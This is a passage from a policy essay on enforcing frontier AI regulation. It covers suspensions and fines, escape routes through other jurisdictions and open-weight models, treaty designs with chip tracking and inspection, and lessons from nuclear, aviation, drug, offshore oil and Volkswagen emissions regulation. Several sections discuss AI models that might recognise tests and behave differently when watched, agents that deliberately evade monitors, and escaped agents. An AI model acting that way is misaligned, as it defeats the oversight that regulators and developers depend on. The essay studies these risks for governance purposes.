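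Suspending a company's permission to operate is a more believable threat, because the regulator can lift the suspension after a week. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose about $137 million each day it couldn't sell its models, nearly 14 times the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine. The lost revenue would reach $16 billion after about 117 days, although the company would save some costs. The regulator would only need to prove that the developer no longer met the conditions of its permission, not that anyone meant to break the law.

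Suspension also reduces the gain from the violation. Suppose Alder's $4 billion builds up evenly over four years, and if the regulator catches the violation, it stops it after one year. Alder then has a one-in-four chance of keeping $1 billion and a three-in-four chance of keeping all $4 billion, for an average gain of $3.25 billion. The penalty needed to deter it falls from $16 billion to $13 billion. A fine alone would let Alder keep the benefits of the violation, including any lead over its rivals.

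A sales ban would not hurt a developer that sells nothing. If the developer does sell its model, a ban could cut off hospitals and other customers that rely on it, so the regulator might hesitate to order one. The regulator could instead suspend only Alder's permission to use AI for research, which would take away the benefit Alder had probably broken the rule to get.

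## Developers and governments beyond the reach of the rules

Suspending Alder's permission to use AI for research works only where the regulator's law applies. Alder could move its research abroad, or a foreign rival could continue its own. Someone could publish a similar model for anyone to download, and the government could exempt one of its own projects. All of these escapes have limits, and the most important is usually the supply of chips.

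### Moving abroad

Alder's model would be easy to move to another country. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. Export law can forbid such transfers. A US rule from January 2025 would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

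The rest of the company would be much harder to move. To run the model as a large research team, Alder would need tens of thousands of chips in the new country. 100,000 of these chips use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Alder's researchers would have to move too, and many might prefer to join a rival at home.

But Alder could keep its headquarters in place and run only the forbidden experiments at a data centre abroad. A legislature can forbid this by regulating what its country's companies do anywhere in the world, although inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter the data centre.

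The European Union relies on access to its market to regulate foreign developers. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine the developer or take the model off sale. Few developers would give up their European customers to avoid writing a safety report, but these penalties have little effect on a company that sells nothing there.

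### Foreign rivals and the supply of chips

Foreign developers that avoid a country's market may still need its chips, or those of its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's own supply chain is still developing.

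American export controls had a large gap, because Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China without importing them. A US rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

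Export controls can slow a developer that safety law can't reach, but they are a poor substitute for safety law. They slow careful and careless developers alike, and they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. They might do more for safety if governments offered to sell chips to countries whose developers accepted inspections.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. A regulator can punish the developer afterwards but can't recall the copies.

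The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. The gap is also longer if the comparison includes the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

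If an American law kept a closed model off the market because it was too good at hacking, an open-weight model with similar skills might appear about half a year later. Banks and hospitals could use that time to fix weaknesses in their software, but the law would only postpone the danger unless the developers of open-weight models held back too.

Access to chips limits what people can do with a downloaded model. A criminal could run a few copies, but running a million would require a large data centre or a cloud company willing to rent one out. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using open models already published, but they think governments could prevent major changes to them by banning large amounts of further training.

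An intelligence explosion would make the gap between the leading developer and its followers more important. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times better than that of a developer three months behind. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's software is about 90 times better. More of the danger would then come from the leading company's internal models, and less from open-weight models.

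### Governments that exempt themselves

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have good reasons to keep such work secret, but a military laboratory could start an intelligence explosion as easily as a company could. A developer like Alder might seek a defence contract to keep the regulator from seeing its riskiest research.

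Fines are almost useless against a government project, because the government would be paying itself. But legislators control the budget, and the project would compete with companies for chips and researchers. Legislators could also require contractors to follow the ordinary rules on government work, and send inspectors with security clearances into secret projects.

Foreign governments' secret projects are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think large ones probably don't exist yet, but some may appear as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. Other countries would have to rely mainly on their intelligence services to find such projects.

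### Whether binding rules would give China the lead

The most common objection to binding rules for American developers is that Chinese developers would overtake them. China's government might then gain a decisive military advantage, and the world would face the same dangerous systems, managed less well. Some supporters of a slowdown share part of this worry. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

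The objection is stronger against rules that would use up more of the lead. If the lead is three months, a one-day delay to set up monitoring for a security test would use up about 1% of it. A 45-day emergency order would use up about half, and a 90-day licence review nearly all of it. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to reject reporting and monitoring, but a serious reason to hesitate over a long pause by one country. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

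Some safety rules would protect the lead. A spy who stole Alder's best model could quickly erase the company's advantage, so requiring developers to guard their models against theft helps the country that imposes the rule. Chinese developers may also depend partly on American progress, since they can train their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, they would slow down somewhat if American developers did, though nobody knows by how much.

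Another reply is that being first is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. How far this answers the objection depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and a Chinese lead would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The rule is then worth having unless it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by more than ten percentage points. Someone who agrees about the technology but thinks a Chinese lead would be half as bad as the catastrophe would set the limit at two points, and so could oppose the same rule.

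The objection also assumes that China would leave its own developers free of such requirements. This has become less certain, because China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). In the same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the agency has only announced its plans, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether China enforced any resulting law against its own leading companies or its army.

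### Appeals for joint limits

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It expected to slow or pause only if other developers near the frontier did too, and if everyone could verify it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Even if Anthropic had a commercial motive, it could still be right that rivals would need to verify each other's compliance.

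*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they wanted governments involved because both companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

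On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain chairs the group next year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and any new global structure to constrain AI.

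Trump was blunter on 26 September, when he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine efforts with China because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). If the lead is that large, the United States can adopt some safety rules without losing it, but Raschka's figure of three months suggests a smaller lead.

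The two governments did agree that day to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could matter a great deal if an escaped agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position while China is behind and the United States refuses global regulation. The best test of his commitment would be an offer to admit inspectors.

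### Two designs for a treaty

Trump's refusal makes a treaty unlikely for now, but two detailed proposals show what one might contain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless the risks turn out to be unacceptable. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose halting progress towards it first, perhaps for decades, and lifting the restrictions only when researchers have shown that they can build it safely.

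| | Conditional treaty | Agreement to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Strict oversight above a set amount of training compute | Approval needed above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 |
| Inspectors | A network of national AI safety institutes | Mainly Americans and Chinese, coordinated by a joint technical body |
| What they examine | Models, information security and company governance | Training code and data, chips, and researchers' work |
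| Response to danger or a violation | The institutes can pause development | Orders to pause, then sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The conditional treaty would require much less of countries, so more of them might sign. Its weakness is that tests can't yet certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. The institutes would have the power to stop a project but no agreed way of deciding when to use it, and each might be lenient towards its own country's companies. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Europe, North America, Japan and Singapore, so the network would also need a Chinese member.

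The agreement to halt replaces most of that judgement with numerical limits. Its ban starts at a hundredth of the usual American threshold and would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Below that limit, each training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would first check that it used only methods on an approved list. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. This is unusually fast for a treaty and would be useful if progress is accelerating.

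Chip tracking would make the limits enforceable, because audits reach only developers that have declared themselves, and finding the others means finding their hardware. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days after that. Any transfer of chips would need approval, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would generally be unable to buy new chips, which gives them a reason to join.

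Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster would struggle to break the ban unless training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same cluster could reach in 81 days an ability that used to take 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training as well.

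Under the inspection rules, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratory. The other would then have to rely on spies and satellites, although the refusal would be a strong warning.

Other countries would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if necessary. The threat of disruption would deter a small country, but it is much harder to imagine other countries acting on it against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Countries would also need very good evidence of a violation, because one that mistook an ordinary data centre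 for a secret superintelligence project might attack it. A process for settling disputes is meant to reduce that danger.

### What inspectors could detect

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and probably ones with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, though 100 is well above their limit of 16. To find smaller sites, governments would need sales records, compulsory reports, interviews and informants.

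Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what they are being used for. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could limit connection speeds to prevent a company from training new models while letting it run existing ones. They could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Security features inside the chips could eventually let inspectors do some of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be possible in months.

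*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways of checking compliance with such rules. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of this technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested. The paper also covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

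Scher and colleagues say that a small team researching a new approach to AI software might need only ordinary hardware. For such research, they propose monitoring the researchers instead of the hardware, through interviews, employment records and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Informants could receive asylum for themselves and their families.

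This plan is getting weaker as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That made it fairly safe to leave the models running and focus restrictions on new training. A year later, models were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. An agreement signed now that let those models run would also let them look for better training methods, and there would be fewer human researchers to interview.

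Inspectors would then have to read what the models wrote. OpenAI could generate 10^13 tokens a day, and reading a 1% sample would take more than 600,000 people working full time. Inspectors would therefore need AI to do the reading, and each country would have to trust that the AI was not hiding anything from it. The text would also contain customers' private data and companies' secrets.

How much this loophole matters depends on whether a developer can learn enough about large models from small experiments, which research on intelligence explosions has not settled. If it can't, a hidden team would still need a large data centre to test its ideas, and chip tracking would probably expose it. If it can, a team could make rapid progress on hardware too small for anyone to find. A software-driven explosion would also be more likely if such experiments were informative enough, so verification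 would be hardest when countries needed it most.

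## Lessons from nuclear power, aviation, medicines, offshore oil and car emissions

Governments have enforced safety rules on reactors, airliners, drugs, oil platforms and cars for decades, even though companies understood the work better than the regulators checking it. AI regulators would be in the same position. Official inquiries in these older industries have worked out in detail why enforcement sometimes failed.

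### Nuclear licences and safety goals

In 1954 Congress made a licence compulsory for nuclear reactors and left the regulator to decide what "adequate protection" of the public meant. That regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can take years to grant a licence. The company behind two new reactors in Georgia applied in March 2008 and got permission to build and run them in February 2012. The licence also gives the NRC strong leverage over the operator afterwards, because the NRC can keep a reactor shut after a serious fault until it is satisfied with the repairs.

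The Future of Life Institute supports its call for numerical limits on AI risk by claiming that a US nuclear plant may run only if experts approve a study putting its annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. But the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, and one in a million as the guideline for a large release of radioactive material, which usually means that the containment building has failed too. The commission doesn't use either number to decide whether a plant gets a licence, because it concluded in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. It uses its goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and licenses plants that follow the rules.

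The main goals, set in 1986, are that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and that the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer. The NRC put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. By that standard, a frontier developer could create at most a 1-in-2-million chance of human extinction each year. This is 200 times stricter than the 1-in-10,000 limit that the hypothetical developer Alder struggled to meet.

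Even nuclear engineers can't confirm such small numbers from experience. Nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown since one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. By the arithmetic used earlier for Alder's tests, that record shows with 95% confidence only that a reactor's annual risk of a meltdown is below about 1 in 1,500.

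### Inspectors who live near the plant

Before 1978, the NRC's inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. It then began basing inspectors at each site. The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant. They read control room logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask staff about safety concerns. To keep them independent, the NRC moves them on after seven years at most and discourages them from socialising with plant employees. Industry fees pay for most of this oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest the programme as a model for placing outside supervisors in AI companies.

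Inspectors can be on site and still miss the danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel remained where 165 millimetres of carbon steel had been. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC's inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. The NRC had also let the plant postpone the shutdown that would have revealed the damage. CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?* reported that auditors found the NRC had miscalculated the risk of the delay.

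The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine at the time. Repairs and upgrades during the two-year shutdown cost about $600 million, so losing permission to run the reactor hurt the company far more than the fine.

Inspection results also depend heavily on who does the inspecting. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the NRC's four regions and found that the one with the fewest reactors and inspection hours recorded the most minor problems. Its plants may have been worse, but NRC officials and industry representatives also suspected that inspectors were applying the rules differently. An AI regulator with ten supervisors at each developer would have the same difficulty comparing the supervisors' reports.

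Meltdowns are so rare that it is hard to tell how many accidents the inspectors have prevented. The most useful evidence comes from Japan, where a parliamentary investigation concluded that the damage at Fukushima in 2011 was avoidable and resulted partly from a failure of regulation. Good oversight therefore probably matters, but the Japanese case doesn't show how much of the American safety record is due to resident inspectors.

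### Capped liability for reactor accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors, which they were reluctant to do because a single accident could ruin them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total coverage at $15.5 billion. The NRC's figure is over $16 billion, probably because it includes an extra 5% that owners may have to pay if the insurance and shared payments look too small.

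The American pool for nuclear accident claims has been more than enough so far. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. But the operator of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, which is several times the American pool. After an accident that large, American victims would depend on Congress for the rest of their compensation. Because plant owners' liability is capped, they also have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

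One benefit of sharing the cost of accidents is that every plant owner has a reason to want the others inspected, since an accident at any plant can lose them all money. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the operators founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings affect what plants pay for property insurance. It is probably part of the reason for the industry's good safety record since then.

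Six frontier developers could match the American pool of $15.5 billion by pledging about $2.6 billion each, and they could afford much more. But $15.5 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in Alder's example.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Delegation saves public money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best, but those engineers work for the company selling it.

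The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also let MCAS act on a reading from a single sensor and, with the FAA's agreement, left the software out of the pilots' manual.

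A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

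*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty assumptions and secrecy at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. He also found that the process did not make the Boeing employees acting for the FAA independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer followed every step of its framework without understanding the one change that made the model dangerous.

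Boeing's influence over the FAA continued after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that, while the FAA was clearing the MAX to fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced its simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In 2022 DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil penalties. Boeing had settled a criminal charge in 2021 for $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million of that, and the grounding cost Boeing roughly 80 times as much, about $20 billion.

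The MAX is a failure within a very successful system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, radar and training account for much of this, so regulators deserve only part of the credit. But investigators could examine wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators could make every airline fix the faults they found, so individual accidents led to improvements across the industry.

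### Medicines and the burden of proof

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine without testing its safety. It contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Selling an unsafe drug was not in itself illegal, so the government had to prosecute the company for calling the product an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days.

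Thalidomide could easily have reached the American market under that deadline. A company applied to sell it in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for trials. Few regulations have clearer evidence of preventing harm, although the result depended on one stubborn official. Lawmakers who set a deadline for an AI regulator should not make approval automatic when the deadline passes.

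Since 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, and has had to show that the drug is both safe and effective. It normally tests the drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands, comparing them with patients given another treatment or a placebo. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Companies thought all of these drugs promising enough to pay for trials, so a developer's confidence in its own product is weak evidence that the product is safe and effective. The FDA also arranged a review of drugs approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

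The standard also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients each year, though some of the missing drugs would surely have been useless. Officials will tend to be too cautious, because people who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than people killed by a bad one.

A 1992 law charged drug companies fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, which reduced the delay without lowering the standard. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn. But in return for the fees, the FDA had to meet deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have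 safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. This suggests that hiring enough reviewers is a better way to reduce delays in AI licensing than rushing too few of them.

Putting the burden of proof on drug companies works because they can meet it with controlled trials. Alder has no equivalent, because it could never run enough tests to rule out a small risk of catastrophe, and there is no comparison group for a system that could affect the whole world.

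### Offshore oil and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspection had been so superficial that it was of little use as a test of safety.

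Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government and industry accepted them all. The most important was to replace detailed rules about equipment with a safety case for each installation. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under regulations made in 1992, an installation can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

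Cullen also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy had been both promoting oil production and policing its safety, so the government moved safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict by putting AI oversight in the US Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

The evidence that safety cases work is encouraging but indirect. Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The United States did not require safety cases, but it also differed from European countries in other ways, and the figures include all fatal accidents, even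 falls and crane accidents that have little to do with a safety case.

An accepted safety case doesn't guarantee a safe platform. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which had needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found equipment in poor condition on many of them.

The harshest criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation, which borrowed the method. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and nobody checked their work properly. AI safety cases could fail in the same way if developers treat years without a catastrophe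 as proof that the next model is safe.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers test their own vehicles for pollution in a laboratory, on rollers, following a fixed driving pattern. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test from the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

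American regulators already knew about this kind of cheating. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties over engines that polluted much more on the highway than in the test. But regulators still relied mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

Volkswagen's cheating was discovered because a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on real roads in 2013. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and found the update had not solved the problem. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models.

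In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. Its total costs worldwide, including buying back cars, have passed €30 billion. An American court also sentenced one manager to seven years in prison. A 2015 study estimated that the excess pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths, at a social cost of $450 million, just over a tenth of the American penalties.

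They still didn't deter Volkswagen, presumably because it didn't expect to get caught. If its managers had put the chance of detection at 1%, a $30 billion penalty would have meant an expected cost of only $300 million. Enforcement did reduce the harm afterwards. Volkswagen had to repair or remove at least 85% of the affected American cars. The European Union added road tests from 2017, and after that new diesels became much cleaner in real driving.

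AI models that recognise tests are a harder problem than Volkswagen's cheating software. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and measure its emissions on the road, but nobody outside Alder can test its internal model without Alder's permission. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software on purpose and left documents that prosecutors could find. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so there might be no employee who could confess to it.

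### How near-AGI development differs

Regulators of the older industries mostly know what they are trying to prevent. Engineers understand how a reactor core overheats and how gas explodes on an oil platform. The FDA often approves drugs when no one fully understands how they work, but it can count how many patients recover and how many fall ill. AI regulators have neither a good theory of how a near-AGI system might cause a catastrophe nor a safe way to measure how often that would happen.

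The NRC faced a similar problem with sabotage, which it left out of its numerical goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors is more like a saboteur than an equipment failure. The NRC deals with saboteurs by requiring armed guards and staging mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. An AI regulator would probably learn more from regular mock attacks on a developer's monitoring than from an estimated probability.

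A second difference is that Alder's model could change every day after approval, whereas a pill stays the same and a reactor's owner needs the NRC's permission for major changes. Regulators had trouble when products did change. The MAX was the twelfth version derived from the original 737, and the department's watchdog found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with adding new technology to old designs. Piper Alpha's owner had built the platform for oil and later added gas-processing equipment, which put a more explosive process close to the control room.

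An AI regulator could count the companies and their large data centres fairly easily. The United States has 95 reactors in its insurance scheme, while placing two resident inspectors at each of six frontier developers would take only twelve people. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows where every reactor is and whether it is running, whereas an AI regulator could not count the models inside the companies and data centres or any copies that escape.

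Regulators in all five industries learned from accidents that society survived. Congress changed the drug laws within about eight months of the 1937 poisonings and within a year of the discovery that thalidomide caused birth defects. Britain's safety-case regulations came into force nearly five years after the Piper Alpha disaster. In the worked example of an intelligence explosion, a response as slow as Britain's would come far too late. AI also produces small accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and regulators could learn a lot from them. However, small accidents may not resemble a large one, and the first large one might leave nobody able to write new rules.

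A regulator can quickly lose expertise that took a long time to build. In 2013 the NRC had about 4,000 employees for 100 reactors and its other work. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found a net loss of about 500 employees in the two years to June 2026. Congress had given the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses, but by July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000. It was also revising 47 regulations, and a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether it had properly assessed the revisions' combined effect on safety. So exempting AI inspectors from civil service pay limits would not be enough if the agency didn't use the exemption.

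AI regulators would start with far fewer experts than the NRC, and the technology would change faster than they could train more. They could use AI to help, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to use it reliably for oversight.

| Regime | Were the failure modes understood? | Did the product stay fixed after approval? | Could the regulator count the sites? | Were accidents survivable and frequent enough to learn from? | Did the regulator have the expertise? |
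|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly, except sabotage | Largely | Yes | Survivable, but major ones were rare | Yes, though it missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse and has recently lost staff |
| Aviation | Mostly | No, designs changed over decades | Yes | Yes | Partly; it did not fully understand MCAS |
| Medicines | Often not, but trials measured the results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially after fees paid for more reviewers |
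| Offshore oil | Yes | No, owners altered platforms | Yes | Yes, including many small leaks | Too little before Piper Alpha, more afterwards |
| Car emissions | Yes | Mostly, apart from software updates | Yes, by manufacturer and model | Yes, but the harm was hard to see | Yes, but it relied on a predictable test |
| Near-AGI development | Poorly | No, models can change daily | Companies and large data centres, but not internal models or copies | Small ones are; the largest might not be survivable | Only in a few small bodies |
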